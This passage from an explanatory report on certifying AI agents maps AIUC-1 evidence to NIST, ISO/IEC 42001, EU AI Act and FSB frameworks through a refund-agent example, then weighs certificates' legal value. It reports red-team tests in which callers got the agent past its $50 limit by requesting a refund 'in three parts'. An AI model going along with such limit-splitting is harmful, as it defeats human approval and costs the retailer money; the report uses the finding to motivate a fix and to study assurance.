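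She then chooses controls. Four come from D003, which restricts tool calls:

- D003.1, authorisation and validation. The payment software accepts only the approved refund tool and checks that the order belongs to the person asking. The vendor added the ownership check after Ms Okafor's complaint.
- D003.2, limits. The agent can pay up to $50 at a time and make up to 20 payments an hour.
- D003.3, records. The software logs every tool call and every rejected request.
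- D003.4, human approval. A supervisor at the retailer approves anything above $50. This control is supplemental, and the vendor has chosen to include it.

E015 also requires a broader log of what the agent received and did. The remaining requirements concern the people and companies around the agent, and each leaves a gap that the officer has to fill herself.

The changes that need formal approval under E004 include changes of model, material changes to the main prompt, added or removed guardrails, and changes to the user's workflow. E004 doesn't mention spending limits, so she adds them to the vendor's list. She also files each dated approval. An auditor who read only the controls under E004 might not ask for these approvals, because the control on recording them is under E007, which AIUC has retired. But E004 itself still requires them, and E008 has a control on keeping decision records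 in one place.

E006, "Conduct vendor due diligence", covers only the providers of AI models, so it does not apply to the payment company that moves the money. The officer also assesses that company and marks the entry as additional to AIUC-1.

E001, E002 and E003 each require a plan for when something goes wrong. E001 covers privacy and security breaches, and its controls call for a response lead, notification procedures, security repairs and rules for preserving evidence. E002 covers harmful outputs that cause significant customer harm, and E003 covers hallucinated outputs that cause substantial financial loss. Both call for a way to communicate with customers and immediate steps to limit the damage, with staff responsible for them.

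None of the three plans clearly covers a mistaken payment. Nobody breached the vendor's security when the agent paid Mr Lind, the payment was an action rather than an output, and $42 isn't a substantial loss. A vendor could argue that E003 covers it, since the agent got the order number wrong. Still, it is odd for an agent standard to have no plan for wrong actions. The officer writes a fourth plan, which names the person who can switch off the refund tool and sets a deadline for paying the right customer.

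### Evidence, a failed test and a decision

For each control, the officer records where the evidence is, who owns it, which version of the agent it concerns and which release of AIUC-1 she used. She also records whether the evidence shows the control's design or its operation.

Before the outside test required by D004, she writes down what would count as a failure. Any payment on another customer's order is critical, and any payment above the limit without approval is major. The testers make 400 attempts to get a refund on someone else's order, and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the success rate of such attempts is therefore 0.75%. The true rate is probably much lower, because ordinary software checks who owns the order and applies the same rule whatever a caller says.

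The testers also make 200 attempts to get around the limit, and nine succeed. In one, the caller asks for a refund on a $120 coffee machine "in three parts", and the agent pays $40 three times. Each payment is below the limit, so no supervisor reviews it.

The officer records a major finding, and the engineers change the payment software to add up all refunds on an order. Once the total passes $50, the request goes to a supervisor. The testers make 200 new attempts, some with requests spread over several days or chats, and none succeeds.

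Some risk remains. A thief with a customer's password would pass the ownership check, and so would a real customer who lied about a broken lamp. If the agent malfunctioned, the retailer could still lose $6,000 in the six hours it takes to notice. The retailer decides whether to accept these risks, and its head of customer service does so in writing for six months, on condition that the limits don't change.

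### The mapping

The officer can now map the evidence, using NIST's labels for how one item can support another. The Act's duties may not apply to a refund agent, so the EU column shows where the evidence would belong if they did.

| Evidence | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act | FSB practice | Relation | Shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tools and ownership check (D003.1) | Map 4.2, controls for components | Clause 8.3, risk treatment | Article 15, robustness and security | 11, cyber and ICT risk | Example of | Design |
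| $50 cap and hourly limit (D003.2) | Manage 1.3, responses to priority risks | Clause 8.3, risk treatment | Article 9, risk management | 11, cyber and ICT risk | Example of | Design |
| Last quarter's tool calls (D003.3) | Measure 2.4, monitoring in production | A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Article 12, record-keeping | 11, cyber and ICT risk | Integral to | Operation |
| Supervisor's approvals (D003.4, supplemental) | Map 3.5, human oversight | A.9.3, objectives for responsible use | Article 14, human oversight | 10, human oversight | Example of | Operation |
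| Outside test of tool calls (D004.1) | Measure 1.3, independent assessors | A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Article 9, testing | 9, performance management | Example of | Design, on the test date |
| Activity logs and storage settings (E015.1, E015.3) | Govern 4.3, identifying incidents | A.6.2.8, event logs | Articles 12 and 19, logs | 9, performance management | Integral to | Both |
| Change policy and dated approvals (E004.1) | Manage 4.1, including change management | Clause 8.1, operational control | Article 17, quality management | 2, governance and accountability | Integral to | Both |
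| Assessment of the model provider (E006.1) | Govern 6.1, third-party risks | A.10.3, suppliers | Article 25, duties along the supply chain | 12, third-party risk | Example of; precedes for Article 25 | Design |
| Failure plans (E001.1, E002.1, E003.1) | Manage 4.3, incident response | A.8.4, communication of incidents | Article 73, serious incidents | 2, governance and accountability | Precedes; integral to A.8.4 | Design |

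The FSB column follows AIUC's mapping. Where AIUC lists evidence under several practices, the table gives the closest one. For the ISO column, the officer began with Microsoft's crosswalk, which NIST hosts. The crosswalk cites Annex B, the standard's guidance on its controls, so she converted the numbers to the matching controls in Annex A. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which compares the ISO standard with a Singaporean framework for testing AI, gives the Annex A titles. It also resolves two of the labelling errors in Microsoft's document by identifying A.2.2 as the AI policy and A.3.2 as roles and responsibilities.

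She couldn't simply copy Microsoft's matches. For Measure 1.3, on independent assessors, Microsoft lists the ISO clause on the internal audit programme, along with items on risk and impact assessment. An internal audit checks whether the management system meets the ISO standard and the company's own rules. It doesn't involve trying to steal refunds, so the test report belongs under verification and validation.

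Measure 1.3 also has two parts. The first calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who didn't build the system, independent assessors, or both. The outside test is strong evidence for this part. The second calls for consulting users and affected communities where the organisation's risk tolerance makes it necessary. The testers consulted nobody, so it would be wrong to mark the whole measure as met.

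Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds it has already defined. This vendor's D004 report matches because the officer wrote hers down before the testers began, but D004 doesn't require her to. Another certified vendor could have a valid D004 report that doesn't belong in the Article 9 column.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with certain suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. An assessment of the model provider should come before such an agreement, but can't replace it. A new model for the refund agent belongs under operational control in clause 8.1 of the ISO standard, so E004 should be mapped there rather than to clause 6.3, "Planning of changes". Despite its title, clause 6.3 covers changes to the management system, such as a new approval committee.

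The vendor's failure plans come closest to satisfying an item by themselves, because A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents and they contain one. They are much weaker evidence for Manage 4.3, which requires the organisation to follow its processes as well as write them. The officer could add the record of Ms Okafor's complaint, including the date the retailer finally paid her. Article 73 would rarely apply, since a "serious incident" under the Act means something like a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

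The approvals in the fourth row need a closer look too. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. A log entry can prove that the supervisor clicked "approve", but if she approved forty refunds in two minutes, she probably didn't compare any of them with the orders. The officer could record how long each approval took and include a few obviously wrong requests to see whether she rejects them.

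Together, the nine rows refer to nine of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories and five of the FSB's twelve practices, so they would be weak support for a claim that the vendor "covers" either document.

### What stays unproved

Several things that the general frameworks call for are missing from the table, and the AIUC-1 certificate doesn't supply them:

- Whether anyone oversees ordinary refunds. C007 and C009, on human review and intervention, are optional, so the certificate alone is no evidence of human oversight. This vendor has approvals to show only because it added D003.4, and even those don't cover refunds of $50 or less.
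- Whether the agent refuses refunds that it should pay. Every test in the register looks for money going out wrongly. An agent that refused every request would pass them all.
- Whom the agent could harm, and how. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment, which might ask whether customers who write poor English get fewer refunds. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to assess problems that its own tests reveal, but that is much narrower.
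- What affected people think. Govern 5.1 in the AI RMF calls for collecting feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. In AIUC-1, collecting external feedback is supplemental, and the requirement on user feedback is the optional C009.
- Whether the company's management system works. The ISO standard requires internal audits and reviews by top management. AIUC-1's quarterly reviews of decisions under E008 help with this, but its requirement for a quality management system, E013, is optional.
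- Whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI RMF, the ISO standard and the Act all require somebody to judge this, and an assessor can't do it for the company.

Wrongful refusals are the most important gap for the retailer's customers. Every new check against improper payments can also block a proper one. The ownership check, for example, would turn away a woman whose husband ordered the lamp from his account. The officer can close much of this gap cheaply by having someone review a random sample of 100 refused requests each month. Measure 3.3 in the AI RMF also calls for an appeals process for users, which would reveal mistakes that the sample missed.

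The vendor or the retailer has to fill each of the other gaps. The vendor can run its own internal audits. The retailer knows its customers, so it can better assess how the agent affects them. The retailer should also decide how much risk to accept, because it will bear the loss.

The bank also needs to know whether it can trust the vendor's log. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, phrases an outsider's question as "can I believe this one without believing you". Controls that would let the bank detect altered records are supplemental in AIUC-1, and this vendor hasn't selected them. For a disputed fee, the bank can compare the log with its own payment records, but it has no similar way to check what the customer wrote or which document the agent consulted.

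### Raising the refund limit

In November the retailer asks the vendor to raise the agent's limit from $50 to $200 because supervisors can't keep up with Christmas returns. The engineers only have to change one number to do this.

The change makes several pieces of evidence out of date, and the officer has to work through the register to find them. The references in the mapping stay the same. The cap still relates to Article 9 and the approvals to Article 14, so a mapping without an evidence column would look the same as before.

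The possible loss from a single failure rises from $6,000 to $24,000. The head of customer service accepted the risk on condition that the limits stayed the same, so his acceptance lapses. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 valid refund requests a month, of which 700 are for up to $50, 250 for between $50 and $200, and 50 for more. Supervisors used to approve the 300 requests above $50 and will now approve only the 50 above $200, so the vendor's evidence of human oversight shrinks by five-sixths.

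Only part of the test report needs to be renewed. The code for the ownership check has not changed, so the 400 failed attempts on other customers' orders are still good evidence. The tests of the limit need to be repeated because the engineers have changed the threshold at which a supervisor sees an order. An attacker can also gain four times as much from each success, so the retailer may want a stricter criterion or more attempts. The model provider's assessment and the logs need no new work, as long as the logs record which limit was in force.

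AIUC's list of triggers for reassessment includes changes to spending authority and approval thresholds. AIUC also advises that if a change takes a system outside its approved envelope, the institution should revisit its decision before expanding the system's use. E004 in AIUC-1 is less explicit. Its examples don't include spending limits, so a vendor that copied them could raise the agent's limit without formal approval. AIUC could fix this by adding spending limits to the examples in the next release.

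### When the standard changes

A revision of AIUC-1 causes the opposite problem, because the evidence stays the same while the references to it change. For example, in the older copy on myctrl.tools, E015.2 is log storage, which is mandatory, and E015.3 is tamper protection, which is supplemental. In AIUC's July 2026 mapping, E015.2 is the record of an agent's full execution chain, log storage is now E015.3, and tamper protection is now E015.4.

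Suppose the officer had written "E015.3: not selected" in an older register. That was a legitimate choice then, but an auditor using the July numbers would take it to mean that the vendor doesn't store its logs properly. The reverse error is worse for buyers. A vendor with ordinary log storage could truthfully write "E015.3: met" today, and a customer using the old list would conclude that nobody can secretly alter the records.

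References to retired requirements, such as E007, are easier to spot. The officer can avoid most of this trouble by describing each control next to its number and recording the release.

Mappings that other organisations publish need the same check. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* compares AIUC-1 with version 1.0 of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. It is meant to identify gaps and overlaps, which makes it more useful than a list of matches, but comments on it were due by 28 December 2025, before AIUC's January revision. Resilient Cyber reports that crosswalks on AIUC's website link every AIUC-1 requirement to existing standards, but links in that direction don't show how much of those standards a certified vendor has satisfied.

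The other columns can change as well. NIST is revising the AI RMF, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, says its guide to record-keeping under the Act is subject to ongoing review. So the officer needs a version or date at the top of every column.

### Where AIUC's mapping to the FSB is generous

AIUC attached its own mapping to its reply to the FSB, listing AIUC-1 controls that could serve as evidence for each of the twelve practices. AIUC describes the mapping as illustrative and limited to "portions" of the practices, and says elsewhere in the reply that AIUC-1 can't replace a bank's board governance, risk management or materiality assessment. Without those warnings, for example on a sales slide, the mapping would appear to cover the practices completely.

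| FSB practice | AIUC's main evidence | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Risk taxonomy, change approvals, acceptable-use policy | Poorly; no role for a board |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Change approvals, failure plans, internal reviews | Partly; reviewers need not be independent |
| 3. AI risks in risk management | Risk taxonomy, tests before launch, logs | Partly; covers the vendor's system only |
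| 4. Organisational adaptability | Regular reviews and retests | Poorly |
| 5. Materiality and risk assessment | Risk taxonomy, scoping | Partly; covers risk but not materiality |
| 6. Selection | Checks on model providers, tests before launch | Partly; concerns the vendor's choices |
| 7. Data governance | Data policies, access limits, isolation | Well for protection, less so for data quality |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Citations, logs, disclosure that users are dealing with AI | Partly; records what happened more than why |
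| 9. Performance management | Internal and outside tests, logs | Well |
| 10. Human oversight | Human review, intervention, approvals | Poorly; nothing on the list is mandatory |
| 11. Cyber and ICT risk | Attack testing, access control, tool limits | Well |
| 12. Third-party AI risk | Checks on model providers, outside tests | Partly; the bank must still check the vendor |

The mapping overstates coverage most for human oversight, which is practice 10. As evidence, AIUC lists C007 and C009, which it labels optional, and human review and approval controls, which are supplemental. The only other item is E015.2, the record of the agent's full execution chain, which is also supplemental, although the mapping doesn't label it that way. A vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate without any of this evidence.

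The first four practices have a different weakness. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) explains that they concern governance across a whole institution and stress the role of its board and senior management. The FSB said at an outreach event in July that the practices were a reference primarily for boards and senior management. AIUC-1's text doesn't mention a board. AIUC lists a vendor's acceptable-use policy under practice 1, but that policy doesn't show that the bank's directors have decided how much AI the bank should use.

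This mismatch between organisations recurs throughout the list. Under practice 6, AIUC counts the vendor's checks on its model provider as evidence about selection, but the bank has to show that it chose the vendor carefully, not that the vendor chose its model carefully. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises financial institutions to keep a central inventory of their AI, and a supplier's certificate cannot replace that inventory. The mapping would fit better if the bank had built the agent and held the certificate itself, although it would still leave out the board.

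Materiality is an especially clear example of a weak match, because AIUC itself defines it as the significance of a use of AI to an institution's viability, critical operations or key legal obligations. An agent that refunds card fees might be trivial for a large bank and important for a small one. The vendor's risk taxonomy would be the same for both, so it can't show which bank the agent is material to.

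AIUC also reuses some evidence. The change-approval control, E004.1, and the basic logging control, E015.1, each appear under five of the twelve practices. Reuse is legitimate and is much of the reason for mapping, but a bank that received the same approval form under five headings might count it as five pieces of evidence.

AIUC's mapping understates how well its standard supports practice 2, which concerns accountability. AIUC says this practice includes keeping audit and testing separate from development. It cites internal reviews, logs and plans as support, none of which requires a reviewer from outside the development team. The quarterly outside tests under D004 would be better evidence, but AIUC lists them only under practices 9, 11 and 12.

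AIUC based its mapping on the FSB's June draft. The final version, from October, also has twelve practices (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*), but the FSB revised the text, so the bank should compare each row with the final wording before relying on it. For this agent, the bank could begin with practices 9 and 11, where the vendor's evidence is strongest, and then ask which optional controls under practice 10 the vendor has selected.

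## What a certificate or mapping counts for with regulators, courts and buyers

Suppose the refund agent's vendor holds an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its own mapping of the evidence to four frameworks. These documents can carry four kinds of weight:

- **Presumption of conformity.** A law treats a product that meets a certain standard as complying with the law, unless somebody shows otherwise.
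- **Statutory defence.** A law lets a company that has broken a rule escape liability if it did certain things, such as following a named framework.
- **Evidence of reasonable care.** No law mentions the document, but a court may consider it when deciding whether the company was careful enough.
- **Commercial signal.** The document helps to persuade a buyer or an insurer.

Only lawmakers can create a presumption or a statutory defence. Courts weigh evidence of care case by case, and buyers can give a certificate or mapping whatever weight they choose.

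| Kind of weight | AIUC-1 certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Vendor's own mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act | None | None | None |
| Statutory defence in Texas | Possibly, through the tests behind it | Probably, if an internal review finds the violation | None by itself |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Fairly good for the agent tested | Modest | Very little without the evidence behind it |
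| Commercial signal | Growing | Strong | Weak |

### Presumption of conformity in the EU

Article 40 of the EU AI Act gives a presumption of conformity to high-risk systems that conform to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a harmonised standard, and CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, then draft it, circulate it for comment and vote on it. The presumption starts only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, and it extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

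An agent that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk under the EU AI Act. If its provider follows a harmonised standard on logging, a regulator who finds the logs inadequate has to show why the agent breaches Article 12 despite the standard. If no such standard exists, the provider bears the full burden of showing that its logs comply.

AIUC-1 can't provide this presumption because it is a private standard that did not go through the European process. ISO/IEC 42001 can't provide it either, because it helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system that ensures high-risk systems comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC have therefore drafted a separate standard for Article 17, prEN 18286. A mapping doesn't help, because it is only the vendor's opinion that an AIUC-1 control is equivalent to an article of the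 Act.

The European standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first to reach public comment, prEN 18286, did so only in October 2025. The standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft. A vendor that claims a presumption of conformity should be able to give the buyer the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

Most high-risk systems don't need a certificate from an outside assessor. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system under Article 43. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

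The eighth area is biometrics, which includes identifying people remotely by their faces. There, the provider can assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or a substitute that the Commission has adopted. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated. AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a lift goes through the assessment that the law on that product already requires.

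It may look odd to a buyer that a provider that checks its own recruitment agent against harmonised standards gets the presumption of conformity, while a rival that pays outsiders to attack its agent under AIUC-1 doesn't. The difference arises because the Act bases the presumption on the criteria used, whoever does the checking. The rival's test report still has some legal use. It can go into the technical documentation, and authorities setting a fine under Article 99 are to consider the technical and organisational measures the company took.

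None of this is urgent for most vendors. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk duties, largely because the standards weren't ready. The duties for the listed uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. An AIUC-1 certificate issued in November 2026 will expire just before the first of these dates, so it can't show that an agent complies when the duties begin.

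### Credit for following a framework in American states

Texas gives companies some credit for following NIST guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

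The Texas law protects a company that discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as through testing, including adversarial testing. An internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risks.

Suppose a branch manager at a letting company instructs its AI agent to turn away applicants of one religion. The company has a defence if head office finds the instruction during an internal review and the company substantially follows the NIST profile. If the attorney general finds it first, following the profile isn't enough, because the company didn't discover the violation itself. The term "safe harbour", which people sometimes use for this kind of provision, greatly overstates the protection it gives companies that use NIST's framework.

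ISO/IEC 42001 is very likely a recognised framework for this purpose. AIUC-1's status is less clear because it is young and privately owned, but the vendor may not need it to be recognised. If one of the quarterly adversarial tests revealed the violation, the vendor could rely on the testing route instead. However, a tester trying to extract refunds is unlikely to discover religious discrimination.

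A vendor that maps its evidence to the AI RMF's 72 subcategories may also have mapped to the wrong document. The Texas law names the generative AI profile, which suggests more than 200 actions under those subcategories. A row in the mapping that shows the vendor has a policy on third-party risk doesn't show that it has taken the actions the profile suggests for that risk.

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, offered companies more protection. It covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and gave a defence to companies that discovered and fixed a violation and followed the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining adverse ones and offering human review. It has no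 equivalent defence, so a vendor's brochure that still cites Colorado as a reason to adopt the NIST framework is out of date.

Congress could also remove the credit in Texas. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises a White House proposal to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was still a proposal when AGORA collected the text in July.

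### Reasonable care in court

Most disputes about a refund agent would involve neither a presumption nor a statutory defence. If Ms Okafor sued the retailer for the $42 that the agent sent to Mr Lind, the retailer would owe her the money however careful it had been, so a certificate would not help it.

Care matters when the claim is for negligence, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

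Air Canada would have had a better argument if it could have produced test records like those AIUC-1 requires for invented answers, especially if the tests had included questions about bereavement fares. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have helped much less, and a mapping hardly at all, because neither would have shown what the airline did about this chatbot.

Full compliance with an industry standard doesn't prove that a company took reasonable care. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

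The same reasoning could apply to a control that AIUC-1 makes optional. If an agent wired $200,000 to a fraudster and a simple approval step would have stopped it, the vendor couldn't safely defend itself by saying that D003.4 was supplemental. The certificate would show that the vendor met the standard's requirements, but the court would still have to decide whether that was enough.

The documents behind a certificate can also hurt the company that holds it. When testers got the refund agent to pay $120 in three parts, the vendor fixed the problem and kept a record of the repair, which is good evidence of care. If it had left the problem alone, the same test report would be proof that it knew. A mapping that marked an ownership check as "met" before anyone had built the check would be worse, because it would suggest that the vendor was careless about the accuracy of its claims as well as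 about refunds.

Under some laws, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care. The EU's new Product Liability Directive works this way for products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Test evidence may still matter, because safety requirements are relevant to whether the product was defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't apply to a missing refund.

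### What Washington has asked for without passing a law

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards for agents, encourages open protocols that let agents work together, and researches agent security and identity. It builds on NIST's January request for information about agent security.

So far the work has mostly produced questions and early guidance. The work on agent identity is the most developed, but an assessor can't certify an agent against a discussion paper and a few posts.

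If NIST publishes a framework for managing agent risks through the initiative, a company in Texas could argue that the framework is nationally recognised, and courts anywhere in the country could use it as a benchmark for reasonable care. An AIUC-1 certificate would then be worth more if AIUC's requirements closely matched NIST's.

The White House has focused on the companies that develop the most advanced models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of checks: internal controls that monitor a developer's models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

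For the third layer, the accord calls for assessments of whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This wording covers operating effectiveness. The accord also calls for the internal controls to be "robust", but it doesn't clearly ask the outside assessor to judge whether they are. Suppose a developer intends to review one in every million conversations for signs of a cyber attack, and always does so. An outside auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, although it would miss nearly every attack.

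Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, raises a different objection in *Schellman CEO* (2026), which is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give experienced testers full access for three months, while the other might hire a firm that helped design the controls and ask it to look at only a few of them.

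Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of their work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from such rules. The objection is still correct, because the word "independent" means very little in an agreement that doesn't explain it. Desai also accepts that auditors alone aren't enough. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

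Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each signatory has since agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have its board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

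This order means a company may hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The benign reason is that an auditor can warn early that a standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that goes on to help write the standards has the kind of conflict Desai describes.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". It could still carry some indirect legal weight. If a signatory never hired an auditor as promised and one of its models then caused serious harm, the victims' lawyers would mention the promise. The accord also leaves open whether the measures will become law.

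The accord matters to the refund agent's vendor only if the vendor buys its model from a signatory. In that case, an outside assessment of the developer's controls would be useful evidence for E006, which requires checks on model providers. But under the accord the reports go to the developer's board, and none of the four layers requires the developer to show them to customers. The vendor should ask for a summary, but the developer may refuse.

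### Britain and Singapore

Neither Britain nor Singapore gives an agent certificate a special legal status, but both have tried to make outside assessments more trustworthy.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats assurance largely as an industry that Britain could lead. It counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and forecasts that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. The 2035 figure is as much an ambition as a forecast. Third-party assessors make up a relatively small part of the market.

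In the roadmap, the government planned to bring together a group to draft a voluntary code of ethics for assessors, set out the skills they need and recommend what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These measures address much of what Desai finds missing from the American accord. If they succeeded, a buyer could ask whether an assessor belonged to a recognised profession, as one can with an accountant.

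The government's website labels the roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government, which left office in 2026, so buyers can't be sure that current ministers will carry out the rest of the plan. For now, a British court would treat an AIUC-1 certificate as ordinary evidence.

Singapore went further on agents in January 2026, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework specifically for agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before using it, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and tell users enough to use it responsibly. It is voluntary, and organisations remain responsible for what their agents do.

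Singapore also runs testing programmes. AI Verify, a government-backed framework with its own software, lets a company test a system and report the results against a common set of principles. It doesn't set a pass mark or guarantee that a system is safe. In 2025 a pilot matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. A permanent "sandbox" followed, extending the approach to agents.

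A report from one of these programmes is more modest than a certificate, but in some ways more useful. The refund agent's vendor would get a description of what the testers tried and what happened, but no badge for its website. A purchasing manager with time to read the report would learn more from it than from a badge, though one in a hurry would probably prefer the badge.

### Certificates in a bank's own decision

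The small bank that wants the agent to refund card fees faces more supervision than the retailer does. AIUC notes in its reply to the FSB that practice 12 in the June draft discusses certifications alongside audit rights, audits shared by several banks, standards and third-party attestations. A bank may therefore use a certificate as one of several ways to judge a supplier, but the bank still makes the judgement itself.

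AIUC agrees, although it would profit from a stronger rule. In its reply, it says that the FSB need not prescribe any particular certification framework, and that "the institution, not the assessor or tool provider" decides whether a deployment falls within its risk appetite. It also asks the FSB to publish an example in which a bank restricted, delayed or rejected an agent because the evidence was too weak. This is a good suggestion, because a bank that approves every agent with a certificate is effectively letting the assessor decide.

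The FSB's practices are voluntary, but EU financial firms already face binding rules of this kind. Under the rules that accompany the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that uses an outside technology service for a critical or important function must not rely solely on certificates and third-party reports over time. It must make sure that they cover the systems and key controls it depends on, that they are up to date and that the assessor is competent. It must also keep a contractual right to ask for their scope to be widened and to carry out its own audits.

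If the refund agent supported such a function at an EU bank, the AIUC-1 certificate would save the bank some work, but the bank couldn't rely on it alone. The bank would read the report, check that it covered the payment tool and the current $200 limit, and keep the right to send its own testers. A bank could reasonably do less for an agent that refunds a few card fees.

### How other buyers use certificates

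Some buyers require a certificate. Microsoft, for example, requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification from some suppliers whose AI systems have sensitive uses. Other buyers accept a certificate in place of part of a security questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions, or use it to choose between similar products. At least one insurer has also relied on a certificate, issuing ElevenLabs a policy on the strength of its AIUC-1 certification.

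Most of the evidence about agent certificates comes from companies that sell or hold them, mainly in announcements. These announcements don't include how many contracts a vendor won because of its certificate or how many buyers read the report behind it.

The evidence is better for older certificates. In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Terlaak and King followed American factories for 11 years and found that they grew faster after obtaining a quality management certificate. Operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect was larger in industries where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. This suggests that certificates win business by reassuring buyers, even when the product stays the same.

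A buyer of AI agents is in that position, because few retailers can test an agent as thoroughly as a specialist can. Agent certificates will therefore probably become valuable to vendors whether or not they make agents safer. The comparison has limits, since a factory may seek a certificate because it plans to expand, and a machine shop changes more slowly than an agent.

A vendor's own mapping is a much weaker signal than a certificate because anyone can make one, but it can expose the vendor to legal risk. US law prohibits deceptive business claims, and the Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies that falsely claimed to take part in privacy programmes. A vendor that advertises "86% aligned with the EU AI Act" should be able to explain what the number means. The vendor might also face a misrepresentation claim if a buyer relied on a false row in the mapping when signing the contract.

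The retailer's purchasing manager can give the certificate more weight by writing it into the contract, without waiting for lawmakers. The vendor could promise to keep the agent certified, to send her each quarterly test report within ten days, and to have the payment software check who placed every order. If the agent then paid another Mr Lind because somebody had removed the check, she could claim for breach of contract without proving that the vendor was careless. She should name the ownership check in the contract, because a promise to "maintain AIUC-1 certification" would leave her arguing about whether D003 required it.

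## Whether the assessor is independent and whether certification works

A buyer learns little from a certificate unless the assessor would have refused it to a bad agent, no matter how much weight a law or contract gives it. For example, a week before the refund agent's certificate is due, a tester might get the agent to pay a stranger. The vendor, with a large customer waiting, might ask whether the finding is really critical. The tester may well hold firm, but everyone being paid for the certificate has a reason to hope the finding isn't critical.

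### Who profits when an agent passes

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* treats this combination of roles as the most consequential question about AIUC-1, and cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. Mindgard adds that Korman's argument doesn't depend on how AIUC has structured its insurance business.

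Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

1. AIUC earns money when a vendor buys certification, and more if the vendor then buys insurance.
2. The vendor chooses and pays its auditor, and can choose another one next year.
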